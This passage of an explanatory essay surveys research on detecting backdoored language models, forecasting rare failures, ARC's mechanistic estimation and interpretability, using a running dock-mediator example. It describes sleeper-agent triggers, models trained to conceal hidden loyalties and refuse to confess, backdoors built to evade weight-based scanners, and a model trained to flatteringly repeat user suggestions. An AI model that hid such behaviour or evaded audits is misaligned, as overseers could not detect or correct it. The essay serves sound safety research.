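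Running a copy on demand still predicts the output whether or not the input contains a trigger, but the output doesn't always show that something is wrong. A "wait" that B obtained with a secret greeting looks like any other "wait". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests methods that flag an input when the network processes it unusually. Once the model had learned the DEPLOYMENT trigger well, the methods detected it with an AUROC above 0.94. A second model misbehaved if the user's biography indicated they were a software engineer. This trigger was harder to detect for methods that look for unusual activations, perhaps because no single word identifies it.

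### Searching for failures

The simplest way to extend coverage is to test rare conditions separately. If one morning in 1,000 has a strike, the operator would need three million ordinary runs to collect 3,000 strike mornings. If it generates strike reports directly, 3,000 clean runs would lower the bound for strike mornings to 0.1 per cent. But the operator can test separately only for conditions that someone has thought of.

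Other methods search for conditions that nobody has named. Their search is easier because a backdoor in a language model often responds to more than its exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of the DEPLOYMENT trigger can be enough, and that in some models a single token from it works. Microsoft's scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, which may include the examples that planted the backdoor. It then scores pieces of this text by how much they behave like a trigger. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it might miss a mediator that favours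 B only a little more often.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the examples. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for this memorisation in one of their backdoored models and found only weak evidence. Their method doesn't need memorised text. They take a public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then look for other prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

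One of their suspect models quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. Mentioning Hogwarts also produced a larger difference than usual, so a tester can get a clue without finding the trigger. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference. The better version of the method scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.18. However, they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. How well the method works for a real tester depends on whether that assumption is true.

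Hidden behaviour is even harder to find when it has no fixed trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them all not to admit it. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58 per cent when a second model wrote varied prompts for the investigator to use. Tools that read the model's activations helped less. The gains were much smaller for models that had learned their behaviour from examples of it, and largely disappeared when those models had also been trained more strongly not to confess.

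These figures aren't a fair measure of how often a search finds a rare condition, since some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers. The investigator was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of each model uncovered the hidden behaviour in all seven AuditBench models it was tried on. The researchers started with 13 models, but six failed an initial check for clearly showing the intended behaviour.

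When a search for failures finds none, the 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't apply, because the search doesn't draw its inputs from the distribution of ordinary use. Any failure it does find is real but may never matter in practice.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst input will be in a much larger sample than they can test. A language model's answer to an input is partly random, so they base the estimate on each input's probability of causing a failure. An input that makes the model fail once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly look fine in a single run, but one can often calculate its failure probability from the model's score for each token. Otherwise, one can estimate it by running the input many times.

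Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one input in *n* exceeds. This is roughly the failure probability of the worst input in a sample of *n*. The method assumes that for large *n*

−log Q(n) = C/nᵏ,

and it chooses the constants *C* and *k* to fit the ten highest failure probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

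Suppose the operator tests 1,000 pairs of reports and calculates, for each, the probability that the mediator sends "go" to both firms. The highest probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸. Ten of the 1,000 pairs, or one in 100, reach at least 10⁻⁸, so Q(100) is about 10⁻⁸. Only one reaches 10⁻⁴, so Q(1,000) is about 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when *n* grows tenfold, and the formula assumes that it will keep halving with each further tenfold increase.

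| Number of inputs | Failure probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

No pair in the test had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, but among 100,000 pairs the operator should expect one that causes a failure about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the inputs. Underestimates are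 more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent, although no single input looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk in their experiments could be high for this reason.

The method assumes that the test and the real inputs come from the same distribution, so it fails, as the 3/n bound does, if a strike changes the reports or B starts looking for useful ones. It also assumes that the worst cases in the test resemble the even worse ones outside it. A backdoor would violate this assumption. If the mediator fails almost every time a report contains a certain phrase and almost never otherwise, the ten worst reports without the phrase don't show what happens with it. Jones and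 colleagues checked forecasts for samples at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas popular language models answer billions of requests a day. Some researchers instead try to estimate the probability of such rare failures from a network's internals.

### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

Better tests and better ways of reading weights can't solve the whole problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that nobody else can detect in a realistic amount of time.

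Their theorems are about classifiers, networks that choose between two answers, such as approving or rejecting a loan. The trainer keeps a secret key that lets the trainer change any input slightly so that the network gives the opposite answer. If the operator of the dock had such a key, it could sell the key to B, and B could alter a few digits in its report to turn "wait" into "go". A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network containing it from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

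The first theorem is about people who can only query the network. It assumes, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). If so, every training method has a possible backdoor for which no efficient algorithm can find even one input where the backdoored network and the original differ. Seeing some of the altered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. Someone who reads the weights might notice this kind of backdoor, but they still couldn't efficiently find an input that activates it.

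The second theorem is that people who have all the weights and the training data can't efficiently determine whether a network has a backdoor. It covers a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and don't change during training. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and newer encryption methods rely on the same assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-layer ReLU networks under a different assumption.

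The theorems mean that more queries won't help someone who runs a copy. The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary reports, because they almost never contain the right alteration by accident, but it doesn't protect against a firm that has the key.

Efficient methods for understanding the weights don't help with these networks either. No efficient method can distinguish honest networks from those with a backdoor, so it must approve both at almost the same rate. If it never approves a network with a backdoor, it can almost never approve an honest one. So even if the operator trained such a mediator honestly, A couldn't expect to find a proof that no small change to a report reverses its advice.

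Neither theorem affects predictions on demand. If B sends an altered report, a copy of the mediator responds exactly as the original does, but nobody can tell from the response that B altered the report.

It is less clear how far the second theorem extends to the networks people use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a related result for deep networks, with a backdoor that is almost impossible to detect even with unlimited computing power. The first layer must again consist of fixed random weights, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Unlike the backdoor in the second theorem, this one lets the trainer find a very different input that produces almost the same output, so the operator could find a report with quite different numbers that the mediator treats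 as nearly identical to B's real one. The paper also describes a 2024 result that covers some language models, but that result requires cryptographic methods far too slow to use, and even models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

Khilar points out that these theorems assume a trainer who constructs the weights, whereas many attackers can only add bad examples to the training data. Khilar's method searches for triggers planted through training data, and does so without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the original model and a few harmless versions, then picks out the token whose effect on the changed weights is most unusual. On two small language models, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. But it failed on all eight backdoored models whose training also penalised them for scoring highly on this test,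 and their backdoors still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the network, so a better test might have found it. No theorem rules out such a test, but a trainer who knew about it could try to evade it too.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies when it is possible to defend against a backdoor whose trigger is chosen at random. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning those functions from examples. With limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning, but it is impossible if the class is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, which work normally and are written so that nobody can understand them.

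One can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the network on many slightly altered versions of an input and averaging the answers. The operator could randomly change each number in the two reports by a few units, run the mediator 100 times and send the most common recommendation. If the mediator favours whoever reports exactly 37 pallets, most of the altered reports would no longer contain that number, so the rule would rarely decide the outcome. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that some such defences work even against undetectable backdoors. Whether they work depends on how the correct answers vary with the input, not on the network. At the dock, averaging would be safe if changing a report by a few units rarely changed the right recommendation, but it could go wrong when one hour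 decides whether a lorry meets its deadline. The operator also has to choose how much to alter the reports, and a trainer who knows this amount can design a backdoor that responds only to larger changes.

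## Estimating behaviour from a network's structure

The mediator's failure rate, the share of inputs on which it fails, is an average. For some networks, one can calculate such an average from the weights without running the network.

### From one neuron to a rare event

Take a single ReLU, the unit that replaces negative numbers with zero, and give it a standard Gaussian input, meaning a random number from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its average output is an integral with an exact answer:

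∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

Running the unit on 1,000 random inputs estimates this number with a typical error of about 0.018. Wu and colleagues trace formulas of this kind back at least to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton.

The same formula works for the four-weight dock mediator. If the two firms' urgencies *a* and *b* are independent and follow the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, then *a* − *b* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 28.3. The mediator's first output therefore averages 28.3 × 0.399, or about 11.3.

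Calculation saves far more work when the event is rare. ARC gives the example of a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone understands the network well enough to establish that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of catastrophe. Estimating this by waiting for catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

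The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If a hidden link between them raised the chance of all three occurring together to one in ten billion, the estimate would be 100 million times too low, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC conjectured, roughly, that deduction can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, given a suitable explanation of the network. ARC called this the matching sampling principle.

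In a first version, each architecture has an estimator, which is an algorithm that outputs a number. It receives the network's weights, an explanation of them and a tolerance ε. The explanation can be at most about as long as the list of weights. The estimator may run for about as long as 1/ε² forward passes, and its error must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output).

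The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can run for as long as 10,000 forward passes take, and its error may be 1 per cent of the output's standard deviation. The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning it must deduce the estimate from the network's structure.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could be "the average is 0.37" and the estimator could repeat it. ARC closes the loophole by dividing the network's input into a context and the rest. The estimator must give the average output for a randomly chosen context, and the explanation can't depend on which context is chosen. At the dock, the context could be A's report. The estimator would then have to estimate how often A gets "go" with that report, averaging over B's possible reports. Since A has 10²⁰ possible reports, a short explanation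 can't list all the answers.

The error only has to be small on average over contexts. Requiring a small error in every context would be too strict, because a context could be a program for the network to run, and an explanation written in advance can't cover every program.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. A researcher at ARC, giving his own view, describes the usual rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to each part of the network as well as to its final output. For example, seeing two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs doesn't justify concluding that they do so in general.

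The method may still choose at random which inputs to check, as long as it corrects its estimate only for those inputs. Banning all random choices would therefore be too strict, but it is a simple approximation to the rule. Nobody can prove or refute the principle until someone defines the word, but ARC considers its own judgement of individual cases good enough to guide research.

People don't need to be able to read the explanation, because only the estimator uses it and they can judge the estimator by its errors. ARC limits the explanation's length because it wants a second algorithm to build the explanation while the network trains.

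ARC's main argument for the principle is that an average too unusual to be a coincidence must have a cause. Suppose a circuit turns 100 random bits into a single bit, and a rough calculation gives a 50 per cent chance that the output is 1, but the true figure is 49 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that the circuit uses the same input twice, a fact that an explanation can include. In the circuit (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), treating the four inputs as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because x₂ appears twice.

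Another possibility is that only ten of the 100 bits affect the output, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to produce a 1, for no deeper reason. An explanation can identify the ten bits, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the samples. If it has time for only 512, it will do only a little better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC claims only that deduction can match sampling in general, although it expects deduction to do much better on networks with a lot of structure.

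Wu and colleagues admit that the conjecture is bold. If true, it would make it possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strategies in the networks' weights, without having them play.

### Following a distribution through the layers

The formula for one neuron gives exact averages for a first layer with Gaussian inputs. It fails at the second layer because the first layer's outputs are not Gaussian and usually depend on each other. Cumulant propagation, the method Wu and colleagues use, keeps an approximate description of the distribution and updates it at each layer.

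The description consists of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means. Second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, which measure how much each variable varies and how pairs of variables vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and higher orders measure finer departures from a Gaussian, or bell curve. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third order up.

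The algorithm starts with the input, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. It then applies the first table of weights. This step is exact, because the cumulants of a weighted sum are weighted sums of the original cumulants. At the activation function, the algorithm replaces the ReLU with the polynomial that fits it best for numbers with that mean and variance. It uses the polynomial to compute the new cumulants and drops all terms beyond a chosen order. It repeats both steps for each layer, and the mean of the final output is the estimate.

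The dock mediator shows what each order adds. Let *z* be the difference *a* − *b*, scaled to be a standard Gaussian. The mediator's first output is *z* when *z* is positive, its second is −*z* when *z* is negative, and each is otherwise zero. Suppose the operator adds another unit that sums the two outputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. This unit measures how far the gap between the firms' urgencies exceeds 1 in the scaled units. The table gives estimates of the unit's average output.

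| Cumulants tracked | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Means | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.238 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.153 |
| Everything up to third order | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

The new unit's input has a mean of 2 × 0.399 − 1, or about −0.2, so the means alone give an estimate of zero. Adding the variances allows for occasional large gaps, but this estimate is too high because it treats the two outputs as independent. They are never both positive, so their covariance is negative and their sum varies less than it would if they were independent. Once the covariance is included, the only error left comes from treating the gap's distribution as a bell curve, when the gap is never negative and its distribution has a long tail on one side. The third-order term corrects most of this error. Sampling would take about 90,000 runs to reach a typical error as small as the remaining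 one.

In a wide network, the dropped terms usually matter less for two different neurons than for a neuron paired with itself. In a random network with *n* neurons per layer, the covariance of two different neurons is typically around 1/√n. The formula for their new covariance uses powers of this number, which quickly become negligible, but a neuron's variance stays around 1, so its powers don't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate the cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once, and at odd orders they also track one extra total. Without these two refinements, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

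The number of cumulants also grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has about 65,000 pairs, 17 million triples and 4.3 billion groups of four. Wu and colleagues store cumulants of third order and above in a compact form, which reduces the computation by roughly a factor of *n* without changing the answer.

### Results on random networks

A forward pass through a plain network with *n* neurons per layer takes about n² multiplications per layer, so 1/ε² samples take on the order of n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches the same mean squared error, on the order of ε², with on the order of n/ε² operations. Constant factors aside, this is 256 times fewer operations for a network of width 256. The theorem covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. It applies to fairly demanding error targets,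 where ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as the network gets wider.

They also tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to get the true averages. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version, the highest order tried, did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware.

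Each layer adds to the approximation error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, using cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If this is right, doubling the number of layers can make the error 16 times larger when K = 4, and doubling the width as well would cancel the increase.

The method does particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used third-order cumulants to estimate the probability that the input to a final unit exceeds 3 in networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. This took about as much computation as 5,695 samples, and the relative error was below 30 per cent even for probabilities of about one in 570,000. A set of 5,695 samples would usually contain no event that rare, and would then only put the 3/n bound at about one in 1,900. The method beat every alternative in the test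 down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million.

All these networks are untrained, with random weights. ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm would drop them. ARC suspects the estimator will need some advice about which ones to keep.

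Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small random network to imitate a larger one. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the small network stopped being random as it learned.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The results on trained networks are much more modest. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 weights. Models in the family that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The goal is to deduce from a model's weights how accurate it is when the numbers are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian.

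The smallest model ARC analyses in the post has ten weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is simply the smaller. ARC also built a perfect version by hand, using only the weights 1 and −1. After reading x₀, it holds two hidden numbers, ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). When x₁ arrives, it adds x₁ to the second hidden number and subtracts the first. The first hidden number minus the second is always x₀, so the result is x₁ − x₀. It does the reverse for the other hidden number and replaces negatives with zero, which leaves

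ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

These are the two outputs of the four-weight dock mediator, with *a* = x₁ and *b* = x₀. If the first output is larger, x₀ is the smaller number and the model picks the first position. Otherwise it picks the second.

The trained model works in nearly the same way, but its weights don't cancel perfectly. ARC shows that the difference between its two scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ positive. Their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four regions, knowing whether a₀ or a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the model always answers correctly. In the other two, which lie along the diagonal x₀ = x₁, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048.

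The model therefore changes its answer along a line tilted slightly away from the diagonal, by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these two regions. It is wrong only between the tilted line and the diagonal. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the total angle of the two gaps divided by a full circle:

(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

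ARC also asks whether this counts as a full understanding, using a method called surprise accounting. The method adds the number of bits needed to check facts about the weights to the number of bits of surprise that remain in the model's accuracy afterwards. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size, takes 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions adds 4 bits, and finding them equal to within one part in 2¹¹ in the other two adds 22. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. ARC calls an explanation complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, but the number of bits of optimisation is itself a rough judgement.

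Checking every region doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The next model takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model, but is less sure.

The third model takes ten numbers as input, has 432 weights and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC has worked out what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Another holds the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that maximum. Others hold the maximum with a different number left out. These values are useful because, if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC used this idea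 to hand-build a model with 22 hidden neurons and 99 per cent accuracy.

But most of the remaining 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to the handmade model's neurons. It also hasn't dealt with the errors in its approximations. So ARC knows a good deal about how the model works but can't turn this into a competitive estimate of its accuracy. In January 2026, ARC posed this as an open challenge and said that matching sampling on most of the larger models in the collection would be a major breakthrough. When it announced a public contest in May, it still described the problem as challenging even for tiny trained models.

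### A public contest on random networks

The contest, which ARC runs with the competition platform AIcrowd, again uses random networks. Entrants write an algorithm that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the final layer. AIcrowd limits arithmetic operations and ranks entries mainly by squared error. Any method is allowed, including running the network, but ARC said that it strongly expected the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely.

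In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

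In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant called jamesrahenry (2026) used a language model to help survey the methods that entrants had published. The successful samplers used a good deal of the networks' structure. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a sampler only needs to average over input directions. Several teams replaced random directions with 66,048 directions spread almost perfectly evenly, which reduced the expected squared error by about a third compared with the same number of random directions in opposite pairs. They also saved computation by skipping neurons whose output was almost always zero.

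One team's sampling entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times lower than the 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ of its formula-based entry (lower is better). But the sampling entry also corrected its results using formulas for the first nine layers, which reduced its squared error by 17.6 per cent.

Another team measured how well formulas could do by giving one the exact means and covariances at every layer. It scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. jamesrahenry treats this as the best score formulas can reach and concludes that they can't win the first phase, because a few entries on the public leaderboard scored better. But the score also beats the sampling entry above, which suggests that much of the formulas' disadvantage comes from errors that build up over 32 layers. In his own tests, the depth at which sampling overtakes formulas rose from about 24 layers at width 64 to more than 48 at width 1,024. If this pattern holds generally,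 the second phase should suit formulas much better.

One of its early entries, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), averages the two approaches, giving 75 per cent of the weight to a formula that tracks covariances and 25 per cent to sampling. These weights are the best if the errors of the two estimates are unrelated and the formula's mean squared error is a third of sampling's. Under those conditions, averaging reduces the formula's mean squared error by a quarter. The entry reports a reduction of 24.85 per cent from its baseline.

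A good score doesn't require understanding. Two teams found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it roughly three times better, and jamesrahenry knows of no explanation. ARC awards a separate prize for ideas and, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, is less interested in finely tuned constants and methods that rely heavily on sampling.

### Rare outputs of small language models

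In ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton also compared methods on very small trained language models (transformers with one, two and four layers). The methods had to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 forward passes, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

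Two of the methods used importance sampling, which runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that choice. If the modified distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each rare output from that input counts as a thousandth of a case. The first method made each input token more likely if, on average, it raised the rare output's score. The second changed one token at a time and so could also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

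The other two methods ran the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from its internal numbers. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The better one split the model's final activations into two parts and treated them as independent. It could then combine any run's first part with any run's second part, so *n* runs provided *n*² artificial cases.

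Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation. The first kind of importance sampling was better on the smaller models, and the second was better on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The bell curve method was barely better than always giving the same answer.

So running the model on well-chosen inputs was the best approach here. It works only if the search can find inputs that produce the rare output. ARC's counterexample is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. But if we treat the function's output as random, the probability of any particular output is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. A backdoor with a secret trigger poses the same problem for a search. Extrapolation doesn't need to find the trigger, although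 none of these experiments included a backdoor.

The experiments were also narrow. Each input token was chosen independently, so the text was mostly gibberish, and the rare event was always a single token. A developer worried about one token could block it with a filter. A mediator that unfairly favours B over several weeks would be much harder to describe as a single-token event.

### Objections and replies

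The theory is meant to cover every network, but its clearest successes are on random ones, and even a trained model with only 432 weights was too hard. The researcher at ARC concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem where it has to identify structure and use it in an estimate. He says that continued failure even on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In the programme's defence, he says that it is recent and that ARC still learns something it needs from each new type of random network.

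Another objection is that real inputs don't come from a known formula. Analysing a mediator's weights can't show how often firms carry fresh food. The ARC researcher accepts this and proposes learning the input distribution from samples while analysing the model mechanistically. He considers this safe because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but nature has had no such training. This seems reasonable for the weather or traffic, but at the dock half of the input comes from B's agent, which may choose its reports strategically.

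The hardest objection for anyone who has only the weights is that the trainer could obfuscate them, so that A couldn't recover the structure an estimator needs. Most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated. ARC proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. A developer could do this, but A downloads the finished weights and has no record of the training.

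The developer could publish an explanation along with the weights, but A would have to trust it. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true. ARC considers this acceptable when the explanation comes from an algorithm that observed the training. A version of the principle with explanations that the estimator can verify would multiply the estimator's allowed running time by the size of the network's description, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice. Even if the extra factor were only the number of weights, it would be 432 for the model that ARC couldn't solve and several billion for a typical language model.

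## Reading trained networks with interpretability tools and language models

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not people can read them. Most research on interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, aims for ones that people can read. Suppose the dock mediator is a language model and has just sent B "go" and A "wait". Running a copy on the two reports gives the same recommendations but doesn't reveal whether they depended on B's fresh food or on a flattering sentence at the end of B's report. A would need to know that to predict what will happen tomorrow.

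### Tracing one answer through a language model

The numbers inside a language model are hard to read partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite these numbers as a sum of features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. There are a very large number of features, but only a few are active at any one token.

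In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku using a dictionary of 30 million features. For each prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew the result as an attribution graph. The points in the graph are mostly features, and the arrows are contributions.

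In one example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital features together raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly bypasses Texas.

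The researchers tested this account by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features instead. The model then answered "Sacramento", which they would have had no reason to expect if "Texas" had been only a convenient label for those features.

The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. They chose the prompts themselves, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would work on everyday requests. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

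The features miss part of the computation. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of a smaller model with features, and the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Each graph therefore includes error terms for what the features miss, and these terms have no readable meaning.

An attribution graph also uses the model's attention from the actual run without explaining it. Attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step. If the mediator drew on the last sentence of B's report, the graph could show what that sentence contributed but not why the mediator attended to it.

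### From one run to new inputs

An attribution graph explains a run that has already happened, so to predict anything with it, someone has to turn it into a claim about other inputs. For example, if the model works out a city's state before naming the capital, it should name the wrong capital whenever it places the city in the wrong state. One could check this by asking the model separately for the state and the state capital of each of a hundred cities.

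*Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) describes a 2026 result by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who found a circuit in language models that suppresses the equilibrium move, defection, when a prompt names the Prisoner's Dilemma. The circuit doesn't do this when the prompt uses neutral labels. So if such a model is deciding whether to share a warehouse, one would expect it to defect less often when its instructions call the situation a prisoner's dilemma than when they use neutral labels. Anyone can test this prediction on prompts that the researchers never used.

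In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested an internal explanation directly on new prompts. Kundu made three pairs of small language models from Gemma 3 270M. One model in each pair learned to answer questions correctly, and the other learned to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger language model, had to work out which was which. It could analyse the weights with code and see which words the models attended to on up to 15 texts of its own, but it could not see their answers.

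Claude was right in all six runs, two for each pair. Each time it also named an attention head, a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw on, as the place where the two models differed. Kundu then measured these heads on 200 prompts that Claude hadn't seen. For all six, attention to the user's suggestion was at least twice as high in the model that repeats suggestions as in the other.

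Claude also picked the right model in all six runs when it had only the weights, but the heads it named in those runs failed the same test. Claude had claimed that these heads copy answer labels. A test of attention can't confirm that, and Kundu didn't test it separately. So a reader can identify the right model even when no one knows whether the reader's explanation is correct.

Running the models would have told them apart much more easily. On 462 test questions, the models trained to repeat suggestions always did so, while the others agreed with a wrong suggestion 16 to 23 per cent of the time. If prompts are independent, one of those other models has less than a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing with ten wrong suggestions in a row. Looking inside a model is more useful when nobody knows which question to ask. Even then it doesn't always help, and in AuditBench varied prompts helped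 more than looking inside.

### Full reverse engineering or partial tools

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of a network or for tools that answer narrower questions. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for such tools in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They think near-complete reverse engineering of large models is unlikely to arrive in time to be useful, so researchers should choose a concrete problem and check whether a method helps with it. The team had already found that features did worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful requests from a model's activations.

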